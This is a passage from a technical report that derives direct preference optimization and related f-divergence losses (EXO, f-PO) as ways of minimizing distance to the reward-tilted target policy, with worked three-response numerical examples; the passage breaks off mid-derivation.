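# Preference optimization as f-divergence minimization toward the reward-tilted policy

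## What policy is preference optimization trying to reach?

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons, in which someone looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. It normally follows pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns the comparisons into a numerical reward and then trains the model to earn a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the same paper introduced, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In theory, both methods lead to the same probability distribution over responses, which has a simple formula. Training reduces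 the distance between the model and that distribution, and different ways of measuring the distance give different training losses.

### Comparisons, rewards and a penalty

A language model with parameters θ assigns a probability π_θ(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Researchers in reinforcement learning call a distribution over actions a policy, and in preference optimization the word refers to the model being trained. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l. In the textbook setup, π_ref generated both responses.

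Annotators often disagree about which response should win. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two well-known projects. A theory of preference data therefore has to supply probabilities and not just a ranking. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each response has an unobserved reward r(x,y) and that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

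σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response 73% of the wins, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every reward for a given prompt doesn't change the preference probabilities. RLHF fits a reward model to the data by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the pairs.

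With a reward in hand, RLHF trains the policy to maximize, on average over prompts,

J(π_θ) = E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π_θ‖π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from π_θ. The second term is a penalty for leaving the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = E_p[log(p/q)], which is zero when the distributions p and q coincide and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and most of what follows turns on that fact. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty.

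One reason for the penalty, given by Rafailov and colleagues, is that the reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data. But Korbak and colleagues show that removing the penalty would cause problems even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, or on several if they tie. A policy that collapses this way loses its diversity, and its probabilities no longer carry information about uncertainty. Better exploration during training would not help, because the collapsed policy is the optimum of the unpenalized objective.

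### The target policy

The penalized objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β).

Preference optimization aims for the policy obtained by multiplying the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling constant Z(x) is the partition function. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) calls the result the "reward-tilted distribution". A convenient short name for it is "target policy".

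The proof takes a few lines. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

Put this into J. The penalty contributes −β·log(π_θ/π_ref) inside the expectation, the two π_ref terms cancel, and what remains is −β·E[log(π_θ/π*)] plus a constant. For each prompt, then,

J(π_θ) = −β·KL(π_θ‖π*) + β·log Z(x).

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing KL(π_θ‖π*). The maximum value is β·log Z(x), and only π* attains it. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, emphasizes that this result follows from KL being nonnegative and zero only when the two distributions are equal, without differentiation or Lagrange multipliers. The only substantive condition is that Z(x) be finite, which holds whenever the reward is bounded above or the set of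 responses is finite, as it is when response length is capped.

Dymetman traces the exponential form to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and remarks that the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it. The form is still commonly used. For example, *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the same identity for whole rollouts of a reasoning model.

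The penalty, KL(π_θ‖π_ref), measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, while a second divergence, KL(π_θ‖π*), measures how far it is from the target. The penalty is zero at the start of training. The distance to the target is zero only at the optimum, where the penalty is positive.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. From this they argue for the stronger claim that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, because reward maximization without the divergence term degenerates, while other divergence-minimizing methods succeed without being reinforcement learning. The identity cannot settle that dispute, since its two sides are equal for every policy and so lead to the same training. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view does not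 yet explain the regularities other researchers have found in RLHF runs, such as the roughly linear growth of reward with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Still, treating π* as the target allows a choice of divergence, since KL(π_θ‖π*) is only one of those that one could minimize.

### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, that the reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the tilting factors are 1, e ≈ 2.72 and e² ≈ 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these factors gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which sum to Z ≈ 2.79. Dividing by Z gives the target policy (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). The response that was least probable under the reference model is now the most probable, but the other two still have nonzero probability. (This example and the later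 figures that build on it were calculated for this report.)

Halving β to 0.5 squares the tilting factors, which become 1, 7.39 and 54.6, and changes the target to (0.04, 0.16, 0.80). Doubling every reward would have the same effect. The table shows how four policies score on the original objective with β = 1. Its last column gives each policy's distance to the β = 1 target.

| Policy | Probabilities | Expected reward | KL(π_θ‖π_ref) | Objective J | KL(π_θ‖π*) |
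|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Target for β = 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Target for β = 0.5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Always response 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

In every row, the last two columns add up to log Z ≈ 1.03, as the identity requires. The collapsed policy, which always gives the best response, has the highest reward but does worse on the objective than the untrained reference model, π_ref. Halving β raises the target's expected reward by about 0.4 and nearly triples its divergence from π_ref. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the collapsed policy, and when β is very large, the target is almost the same as π_ref.

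### Other divergences, same target

Both orders of the KL divergence belong to a larger family. Take a convex function f on the positive numbers with f(1) = 0, called the generator. The f-divergence between p and q is

D_f(p‖q) = E_q[f(p/q)].

An f-divergence between distributions p and q is the average, over draws from q, of a function of the ratio p/q. The general definition has an extra term for outcomes that have positive probability under p but zero probability under q. That term is zero here because, with finite rewards, π* gives positive probability to every sequence that π_ref does, and a standard language model gives every sequence some probability.

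The main papers disagree on which KL direction to call forward and which to call reverse. By convention, the forward KL puts the target first, KL(π*‖π_θ), and the reverse KL puts the policy first, KL(π_θ‖π*). *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu et al., 2024) follows this convention, classifying DPO as minimizing the forward KL and its own method, efficient exact optimization (EXO), as minimizing the reverse KL. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang et al., 2025) presents a general family of preference losses, one for each generator, and swaps the names, so that DPO becomes the reverse-KL member and EXO the forward-KL member. Its survey of related work, however, describes EXO as minimizing the reverse KL. The two papers agree on the mathematics. From here on, forward and reverse KL have their conventional meanings, whatever the cited paper calls them.

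The next table lists the generators that Han and colleagues use, with u = π_θ/π*. The last column gives each divergence between the reference model and the example's β = 1 target.

| Divergence | Generator f(u) | Value at π_θ = π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log u | 0.323 |
| Reverse KL | u log u | 0.327 |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | 0.156 |
| Alpha (α other than 0 and 1) | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α) / (α(α−1)) | 0.318 for α = 0.5 |
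| Jeffreys | (u − 1) log u | 0.650 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√u − 1)² | 0.159 |

Several entries are related. The Jeffreys divergence is the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences. The alpha-divergence approaches the reverse KL as α approaches 0 and the forward KL as α approaches 1, and at α = ½ it equals twice the squared Hellinger distance. The Jensen–Shannon generator gives twice the usual Jensen–Shannon divergence. Han and colleagues print the usual formula, with its factor of ½, next to a generator that lacks it. This discrepancy rescales the loss but does not change its minimizer. Because each divergence has its own scale, the last column is not a ranking.

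All six divergences are zero at π_θ = π* and nowhere else. A convex function lies on or above its tangent at u = 1, so f(u) ≥ f′(1)(u − 1). If we set u = π_θ/π* and average both sides over π*, the left side becomes D_f and the right side becomes zero, because the probabilities under π_θ sum to one and the ratio therefore averages to 1. So D_f is never negative. If f is also strictly convex at 1, D_f is zero only when the ratio is 1 for every response, meaning the policies are identical. A model that can represent π* would, with perfect optimization, reach it under any divergence in the table.

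Real models need not be that flexible. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, point out that when a model cannot express the target policy, the closest policy it can express may depend strongly on the divergence used to measure closeness. To see this in the three-response example, take the β = 0.5 target (0.04, 0.16, 0.80) and suppose, artificially, that the model must give responses 1 and 3 equal probability. The forward KL is then smallest at (0.42, 0.16, 0.42), which keeps the target's probability for response 2 and splits the remainder evenly. The reverse KL is smallest at (0.34, 0.32, 0.34), which is also the best policy by the original objective. Every policy that meets the restriction has an expected reward of exactly 1, so the best one is the one nearest to the reference model.

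The restriction matters in principle. Ji and colleagues cite a proof by Lin and colleagues (2021) that models which generate text one token at a time cannot capture every distribution that an unnormalized score, such as a reward, can define. The proof does not establish how large the resulting gap is for a particular model and reward. Go and colleagues also give a second reason the choice of divergence matters, which does not depend on this gap. Different divergences produce different loss surfaces, and some may be easier for gradient descent to descend than others. The familiar contrast between mode-seeking and mean-seeking training refers to the two directions of KL divergence and comes up again with DPO.

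### The DPO loss

Knowing the formula for π* does not make it easy to use. Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of length 20. Rafailov and colleagues found a way for the sum to drop out. They start from the expression for the reward in terms of the target policy,

r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x),

and insert it into the Bradley–Terry model. That model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same β·log Z(x), so the partition function cancels. The probability that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ becomes

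σ(β·log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β·log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))).

In the example the difference inside σ for response 3 against response 1 is 2, the gap between their rewards, and it is 2 for both values of β, although the target policies differ a good deal. The remaining step is to put the trainable policy in the place of π* and fit it by maximum likelihood. Define the margin of a pair as

m = β·[log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))].

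The DPO loss on that pair is −log σ(m). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still presents the method this way. Training starts with π_θ = π_ref, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69. A gradient step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, weighted by β·σ(−m), so pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

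Han and colleagues object that the derivation assumes an optimal policy, which a policy in the middle of training is not. Taken literally, this objection is answered by the fact that any policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, β·log(π_θ/π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues prove in the original paper that every reward function is equivalent, up to a constant for each prompt, to exactly one reward of this form, provided that π_ref gives every response some probability. In the example, the implicit rewards of the target policy are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the original rewards minus log Z. So −log σ(m) is a valid negative log-likelihood of the preference labels at every step of training. But it is not obviously a distance between policies, and the derivation does not specify which divergence from π* decreases when an imperfect policy's loss falls.

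## How can preference pairs measure the distance to a policy nobody can sample?

An f-divergence between the policy and π* is an average over all possible responses. The obvious way to estimate it is to sample from one of the two. Reinforcement learning samples from π_θ throughout training. Sampling from π* is harder because of the partition function. Ji and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2023), who approximate such samples by generating responses and rejecting many of them, but this requires a reward model. Each example in a preference dataset contains only two finished responses and a label. Ji and colleagues showed how to estimate the reverse KL from such data, and Han and colleagues extended the construction to every generator f.

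### Tempering the policy

The construction does not compare π_θ with π* directly. It replaces the policy with the tempered policy

π̂_θ(y|x) ∝ π_θ(y|x)^β · π_ref(y|x)^(1−β),

a weighted geometric average of the policy and the reference model, rescaled to sum to one. It replaces π* with π̂*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)), which is the target policy for β = 1. When β is below 1, tempering pulls the policy back toward the reference model.

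The two replacements, π̂_θ and π̂*, are equal when π_θ = π*. Since π* is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β), raising it to the power β and multiplying by π_ref^(1−β) gives π_ref·exp(r) after normalization. In the three-response example, this tempering turns the target for β = 0.5, (0.04, 0.16, 0.80), into the target for β = 1, (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). Han and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that with unlimited model capacity and perfect optimization, the policy that minimizes D_f(π̂_θ‖π̂*) is π*.

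Tempering is useful because it makes log(π̂_θ/π_ref) equal to β·log(π_θ/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Subtracting the loser's value from the winner's cancels the constant and leaves the DPO margin m, so β appears in the same place in both losses.

Ji and colleagues use a more general version that splits β into a product β_π·β_r, tempers the policy with the exponent β_π and divides the reward by β_r. Setting β_π = β and β_r = 1 gives the version above. Setting β_π = 1 and β_r = β removes the tempering and compares π_θ with π* itself, as reinforcement learning does. Every split has the same optimum if the model can represent π*.

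If the model can't represent π*, the split affects the result. With β = 0.5 and responses 1 and 3 again required to have equal probability, minimizing the reverse KL without tempering gives (0.34, 0.32, 0.34), as before. With β_π = 0.5 and β_r = 1, it gives (0.30, 0.40, 0.30). The expected reward is the same, but the KL divergence from the reference model rises from 0.070 to 0.084. So for a limited model, EXO is equivalent to KL-regularized reward maximization, with π_θ itself as the policy, only when the split is untempered. Han and colleagues set both β_π and β_r to 0.5 in their experiments on preference pairs.

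### From all responses to K responses

Importance sampling replaces an average over one distribution with a weighted average over another. Here it moves the average from π̂* to the reference model:

D_f(π̂_θ‖π̂*) = E_{π_ref}[(π̂*/π_ref)·f(π̂_θ/π̂*)].

The weight π̂*/π_ref equals exp(r) divided by a partition function, and π̂_θ has a partition function of its own. Both are intractable sums over all responses, but both are also averages over π_ref, one of exp(r) and the other of (π_θ/π_ref)^β. If π_ref generates K responses to the prompt, the averages over those K responses can stand in for the true ones. This amounts to defining two distributions over the numbers 1 to K:

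p_θ(i) = exp(g_i) / Σ_j exp(g_j), where g_i = β·log(π_θ(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)),

p_r(i) = exp(r_i) / Σ_j exp(r_j).

The loss is the average, over prompts and sets of K responses, of

D_f(p_θ‖p_r) = Σ_i p_r(i)·f(p_θ(i)/p_r(i)).

Han and colleagues leave out the sum over i when they print the formula for general K, but include it when K = 2.

Suppose K = 3 and the reference model produces each of the example's three responses once. Their rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give p_r = (0.09, 0.24, 0.67). At the start of training every g_i is zero, so p_θ = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 affect only how often each response appears in the data, not p_r or p_θ, so the estimate depends on the data coming from π_ref.

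### Two responses and a label

With K = 2, normalizing over the samples gives logistic functions. The policy's share for the winner becomes σ(m), and the reward's share becomes σ(r_w − r_l), which is the Bradley–Terry probability that annotators prefer the winner. Write p for that probability. The loss on a pair is then

p·f(σ(m)/p) + (1 − p)·f(σ(−m)/(1 − p)).

What started as a divergence between two distributions over all possible text is now a comparison between two win probabilities.

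Most preference datasets record who won and no rewards, so p is unknown. Ji and colleagues and Han and colleagues both fill the gap with label smoothing, setting p = 1 − ε for a small positive ε. This gives the final pairwise f-PO loss:

L(π_θ) = E[(1 − ε)·f(σ(m)/(1 − ε)) + ε·f(σ(−m)/ε)].

Smoothing is necessary for some generators because a label of exactly zero would put a zero in the denominator. For the reverse KL, where f(u) = u log u, the loser's term is σ(−m)·log(σ(−m)/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. For the forward KL, where f(u) = −log u, the loser's term vanishes as ε shrinks, leaving the DPO loss. Han and colleagues use ε = 0.001 in their preference experiments, which amounts to assuming a reward gap of about 6.9 on every pair, regardless of how much the annotators disagreed. This changes the optimum and affects calibration, as a later section explains.

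This substitution is unnecessary with a reward model, which supplies r for each response. Both groups also ran experiments with reward models, and Han and colleagues used four responses per prompt in theirs.

### What the theorems prove

Han and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that as K goes to infinity, the K-sample loss becomes D_f(π̂_θ‖π̂*). Ji and colleagues had proved the corresponding result for EXO, whose gradient approaches that of the reverse KL. Both proofs replace the sums in the denominators with their limits. This step is sound when the set of responses is finite and every response has positive probability, because the ratios are then bounded.

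Han and colleagues call the objective an "unbiased optimizer" of the divergence, but "consistent" would be the accurate term. An unbiased estimate has the right average at every sample size, and their theorem concerns only the limit. The average of exp(r_j) over K responses is an unbiased estimate of its partition function, but the loss divides by that average, and the reciprocal of an unbiased estimate is generally biased. In the three-response example with β = 1, the forward KL between the target and the untrained policy is 0.323, while the expected pairwise loss, computed from the true Bradley–Terry probabilities, is 0.112.

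The value of a pairwise loss is therefore a poor measure of distance. At the start of training, σ(m) is ½ on every pair, so the forward-KL version cannot exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69, however far the target is from the reference model.

The location of the minimum is a different matter, and here two responses are enough. Suppose that p is the true Bradley–Terry probability for each pair and that the expected loss is zero. The loss on each pair is itself an f-divergence and cannot be negative, so it must be zero on every pair that π_ref can produce. That forces σ(m) = σ(r₁ − r₂), and because σ is strictly increasing, the difference in β·log(π_θ/π_ref) between any two responses equals the difference in their rewards. Comparing every response with a single fixed one shows that

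β·log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y) + C(x)

for some constant C(x). The policy's probabilities must sum to one, which leaves −β·log Z(x) as the only possible constant, and so π_θ = π*.

Several papers reach versions of this conclusion. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) recasts DPO as matching the policy's probability ratios to ratios in the preference data, and notes that such ratios uniquely identify the optimal policy. An older result comes from noise-contrastive estimation, which fits a probability model by training it to tell real data from artificial noise. The ranking variant trains the model to pick the real item out of a set. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (2018) proves that this variant converges to the right answer with any number of noise items, including one.

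Real datasets fall well short of what the argument requires. If a prompt has a single pair, zero loss fixes the ratio between the two probabilities but not their sum, so both can fall together. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) attribute the well-known decline in likelihoods during DPO training to this freedom in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. Their remedy, NCA, classifies whether a single response came from π* or from the reference model. The correct classification depends on the size of π*/π_ref for that one response, so the loss constrains each log ratio individually and not only the differences between them.

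### When the loss is a lower bound

The same paper also interprets the K-sample loss as a guessing game. Someone draws one response from the target policy and K − 1 from the reference model, shuffles them, and asks which one came from the target. Chen and colleagues show that the correct probabilities are exactly p_r, which depends only on the rewards. A player who believed that the hidden response came from π̂_θ instead of the target would answer with p_θ.

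This leads to a bound. (The derivation is this report's own.) Let P be the joint distribution of the hidden position and the K responses when π̂* supplies the hidden one, and let Q be the same when π̂_θ supplies it. Only the hidden response has a different distribution under P and Q, so KL(P‖Q) = KL(π̂*‖π̂_θ). The chain rule for KL splits this divergence into one part for the responses and another for the position given the responses:

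KL(π̂*‖π̂_θ) = KL(P(y₁,…,y_K)‖Q(y₁,…,y_K)) + E_P[KL(p_r‖p_θ)].

The first term on the right cannot be negative. The second is the forward-KL version of the K-sample loss, averaged over sets with one response from the target. The loss therefore never exceeds the true divergence, and the first term is the difference between them. In the untempered version, with r/β in p_r and an exponent of 1 in p_θ, the upper bound is KL(π*‖π_θ) itself.

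The next table gives the expected forward-KL loss for the untrained policy in the three-response example, with β = 1.

| Source of the K responses | K = 2 | K = 4 | K → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from π_ref | 0.112 | 0.211 | 0.323 |
| One from π*, the rest from π_ref | 0.145 | 0.230 | 0.323 |

A related bound comes from the study of InfoNCE, a loss from representation learning in which a model picks a real sample out of a batch of noise. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, consider the divergence between real data and noise, without a policy in training. If D is the KL divergence between the two, they prove that the InfoNCE estimate of it is at most

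D − log(1 + (e^D − 1)/K)

in natural logarithms, and also at most log K. When π_θ = π_ref, the mixed-source loss in the table is the best value that the InfoNCE estimate can reach. The formula gives ceilings of 0.148 and 0.232, just above the table's 0.145 and 0.230.

The gap becomes severe for more distant targets. If D were 10, it would take about 22,000 responses per prompt to bring the gap below log 2. Ryu and colleagues conclude that InfoNCE should not be used as a direct estimate of the divergence at any finite K. They also find that it recovers the ratio between the two distributions only up to an unknown constant. A language model avoids the second problem because its probabilities sum to one.

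Preference data normally don't contain a sample from π*, and without one the guarantee fails. For example, if β stays at 1 but the third response's reward rises from 2 to 6, the target gives that response 98% of the probability. A policy that matches this probability but swaps the small probabilities of responses 1 and 2 has a true forward KL of only 0.0019, because the target almost never produces either response. But about 30% of pairs from the reference model consist of responses 1 and 2, and the expected loss on reference pairs is 0.032, about 17 times the divergence it is supposed to estimate. If one response in each pair comes from the target instead, the expected loss is 0.0011, which is within the bound.

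The derivation by Chen and colleagues shows where the two sampling schemes differ. Their exact objective weights each response from the reference model by exp(r/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) is the true partition function, and so reproduces the guessing game's average without sampling from π*. Their practical loss, InfoNCA, replaces Z(x) with an average over the same K responses. Every set then has the same total weight, whether its responses are likely or unlikely under the target. The minimum is still at π* for a sufficiently flexible model, but the bound no longer applies.

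A version of the chain-rule argument also applies to EXO's reverse KL, with P and Q swapped and the hidden response drawn from the tempered policy. A dataset collected before training can't supply that response once the policy has changed. The f-divergences in general have no additive chain rule of this form, so the argument doesn't cover the whole f-PO family.

Experiments leave it unclear how much a small K hurts performance. In a task that rewarded positive movie reviews, Ji and colleagues found that EXO's trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model began to stabilize as K rose. Results with the forward-KL loss improved when K went from two to four but worsened at eight, a decline they attribute to the forward KL itself. Chen and colleagues, whose InfoNCA is the same K-response loss, report that more responses per prompt can improve performance.

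### Who wrote the responses?

Both theorems assume that π_ref generated every response in the data. This assumption is false for several of the experiments in the two papers. Both groups fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a 2023 model, on preference pairs from a 2020 summarization dataset and a 2022 dialogue dataset, so no version of Pythia could have written those responses. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution behind the preference data is unknown, and mention that a more advanced model may have produced the winning responses.

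If some other source μ wrote the responses, then as K grows, the loss approaches the f-divergence between a different pair of distributions, μ·(π_θ/π_ref)^β and μ·exp(r), each rescaled to sum to one. (This result and the next example are also this report's own.) If μ can produce every response, the divergence is still zero only at π_θ = π*, so a flexible enough model with unlimited data would still reach π*.

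A limited model can learn a different policy when its training data come from a different model. Consider the earlier example with β = 0.5, no tempering, and a model that must give responses 1 and 3 equal probability. With data from the reference model, minimizing the forward KL gives (0.42, 0.16, 0.42), as before. If the data instead come from a stronger model that produces the three responses with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, minimizing the large-K loss gives (0.45, 0.10, 0.45). The generator is the same in both cases, but the mismatched data change the divergence that training minimizes.

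The mismatch is less of a problem for DPO's original justification. Maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model takes the two responses as given and models only the label, so it remains valid regardless of where the responses came from. The f-PO family relies on the stronger claim that a loss minimizes a particular divergence from π*, and the mismatch weakens that claim.

Ji and colleagues reduce the mismatch by fine-tuning the reference model on text from the same domain, or on the winning responses when no such text is available. Fine-tuning on winners can only partly fix the mismatch, because the data also includes losing responses, and a reference model that imitated the winners perfectly would produce too few responses like those.

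A more direct remedy is to have the reference model write new responses. Han and colleagues did this in part of their benchmark tests, using datasets in which instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Mistral answered the prompts again and reward models chose the winners. They describe this as approximating an on-policy setting, in which the model being trained generates its own data. The construction requires only that the responses come from π_ref, which stays frozen, so a single dataset can serve for the whole run.

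In those tests, however, Han and colleagues replaced the margin with a variant from SimPO, an earlier method. This variant divides each log-probability by the length of the response and uses a constant γ in place of the reference model's terms. Although the reference model generated the responses, π_ref was no longer in the loss, and neither theorem covers that version. The Pythia runs with a reward model are the closest of their experiments to the theory, because the fine-tuned model generated all four responses to each prompt.

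## Why does DPO minimize a different KL divergence from the reinforcement-learning objective?

Maximizing the penalized reward J is the same as minimizing the reverse KL, KL(π_θ‖π*). Ji and colleagues argue that DPO corresponds to the forward KL, KL(π*‖π_θ), although Rafailov and colleagues derived it from J. This is possible because the derivation takes only the formula for the optimum from J, and all the f-divergences discussed so far have that same optimum. The direction of the KL is determined afterwards, when DPO fits the policy to the labels by maximum likelihood.

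### The direction comes from the likelihood

Suppose that annotators prefer the first of two responses with probability p, and let m be the first response's margin over the second. Maximum likelihood minimizes the average of

−p·log σ(m) − (1 − p)·log σ(−m).

This cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from the labels (p, 1 − p) to the policy's prediction (σ(m), σ(−m)), plus the entropy of the labels, which training can't change. This is the forward KL divergence because the labels, which stand in for the target policy, come first. EXO uses the reverse direction, with the policy's prediction first.

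| Method | Divergence | Loss on a pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Forward KL with ε = 0 | −log σ(m) |
| EXO | Reverse KL with ε > 0 | σ(m)·log(σ(m)/(1 − ε)) + σ(−m)·log(σ(−m)/ε) |

Both losses compare win probabilities, and Ji and colleagues use two theorems to connect them to divergences between whole policies. In both theorems, π_ref generates K responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and K goes to infinity. Theorem 3.2 shows that the gradient of EXO's K-response loss approaches the gradient of the reverse KL between the tempered policy and its target. Up to a constant factor, this is also the gradient of the penalized reward. Because the theorem holds for any parameters θ, EXO has the same gradient direction as reinforcement learning at every step, as well as the same optimum.

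Theorem 3.3 applies to a generalized DPO loss that replaces the logistic function with a softmax over K responses and the hard label with the reward shares p_r. As K grows, p_r(i) approaches exp(r_i/β_r)/(K·Z). Averaging over reference responses with these weights is equivalent to averaging over the target, so the loss becomes the cross-entropy from the target to the tempered policy, and its gradient is that of the forward KL. Ordinary DPO is the special case with two responses and a hard label, and the theorem doesn't establish how closely it follows the forward KL.

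The two losses also have different gradients for a good response that the policy has almost stopped giving. Generalized DPO raises the log-probability of response i in proportion to p_r(i) − p_θ(i), which stays large for such a response. In EXO, the weight is p_θ(i) times the amount by which log(p_r(i)/p_θ(i)) exceeds its average over the K responses. Apart from scale and a constant, that logarithm is the reward minus the KL penalty, so the update resembles a policy gradient, the basic update rule of reinforcement learning. But the factor p_θ(i) makes the update small when p_θ(i) is close to zero, even if the response is good.

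Something similar happens on a single pair. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin upward, for ε = 0.001. (These figures, and those for the example that follows, are this report's own.)

| Current margin m | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.047 | 0.001 |
| EXO | 0.032 | 0.448 | 1.727 | 0.176 | 0.000 |

DPO's gradient is largest on the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly, while EXO's is largest on pairs that are nearly undecided and small on confident mistakes. Above a margin of 6.9, EXO lowers the margin, while DPO keeps raising it. The overall scale of the gradients matters less than their relative sizes, because Ji and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales its steps.

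### Covering the target or choosing part of it

When the policy can equal π*, minimizing either direction of KL gives π*. Suppose instead that the target is (0.48, 0.04, 0.48), with two good responses and a bad one between them, and that the model can produce only binomial distributions with two trials, ((1 − q)², 2q(1 − q), q²). The policy then can't equal π*, because no choice of q makes both good responses likely and the bad one unlikely.

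Let the reference model be the binomial with q = ½, which is (0.25, 0.50, 0.25). With β = 1, rewards of 3.18, 0 and 3.18 produce the target above.

| Policy | Probabilities | KL(π*‖π_θ) | KL(π_θ‖π*) | Expected reward | KL(π_θ‖π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-KL minimum | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 1.59 | 0 |
| Reverse-KL minimum | 0.89, 0.11, 0.00 | 2.08 | 0.64 | 2.84 | 0.95 |
| Target | 0.48, 0.04, 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 3.05 | 0.53 |

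The forward KL is smallest when the policy's average response number equals the target's, which happens at q = ½. The policy with q = ½ is the reference model, so training would change nothing. The reverse KL has two equal minima, the one in the table and its mirror image.

The two divergences differ because the forward KL weights errors by the target's probabilities, while the reverse KL weights them by the policy's. In the forward KL, response 3 contributes 0.48·log(0.48/π_θ), which grows without limit as the policy's probability for it approaches zero. The reverse KL is only log(1/0.48) ≈ 0.73 for a policy that always gives response 1, less than the 0.94 for one that spreads out. Researchers call the forward KL mean-seeking and the reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

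The forward-KL policy still gives both good responses, but it gives the bad response half the time, over twelve times as often as the target does. Its entropy, a measure of spread, is 1.04, compared with 0.83 for the target, and the excess comes from the bad response. The reverse-KL policy gives the bad response only 11% of the time, but it gives one of the two good responses just 0.3% of the time, and its entropy falls to 0.36.

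Ji and colleagues prefer the reverse KL for generating text because, they argue, diversity is worth having only if the samples are good. They add that the reverse KL contains an entropy term, which keeps the policy from collapsing to a single response. In the example, that term does prevent a complete collapse, but most of the probability it spreads goes to the bad response next to the chosen mode, and very little goes to the other good response.

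Mode-seeking behavior also depends on β. With this reference model, the reverse-KL minimum moves away from q = ½ only when the reward gap between the good and bad responses exceeds 2β. At β = 2, the gap of 3.18 is below the threshold of 4, and minimizing either direction of KL gives the untrained model.

The result also depends on K, the number of responses per prompt. If the responses come from the reference model and K = 2, the expected EXO loss in this example has its minimum at q = ½, as DPO's does. The terms comparing responses 1 and 2 and responses 2 and 3 push q equally in opposite directions, and the remaining terms favor q = ½. At β = 1, q = ½ remains a local minimum of the EXO loss until K reaches six. A pairwise loss built from the reverse KL therefore need not be mode-seeking, even where the reverse KL itself is.

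### Can a language model match its target?

Ji and colleagues' case against DPO depends on a mismatch between the policy and the target. They base it on the proof by Lin and colleagues, mentioned earlier, about autoregressive models, which write one token at a time. The obstacle to matching every target is computational. Any distribution over text can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, but under π* each next-token probability is proportional to

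π_ref(next token | text so far)·E[exp(r/β)],

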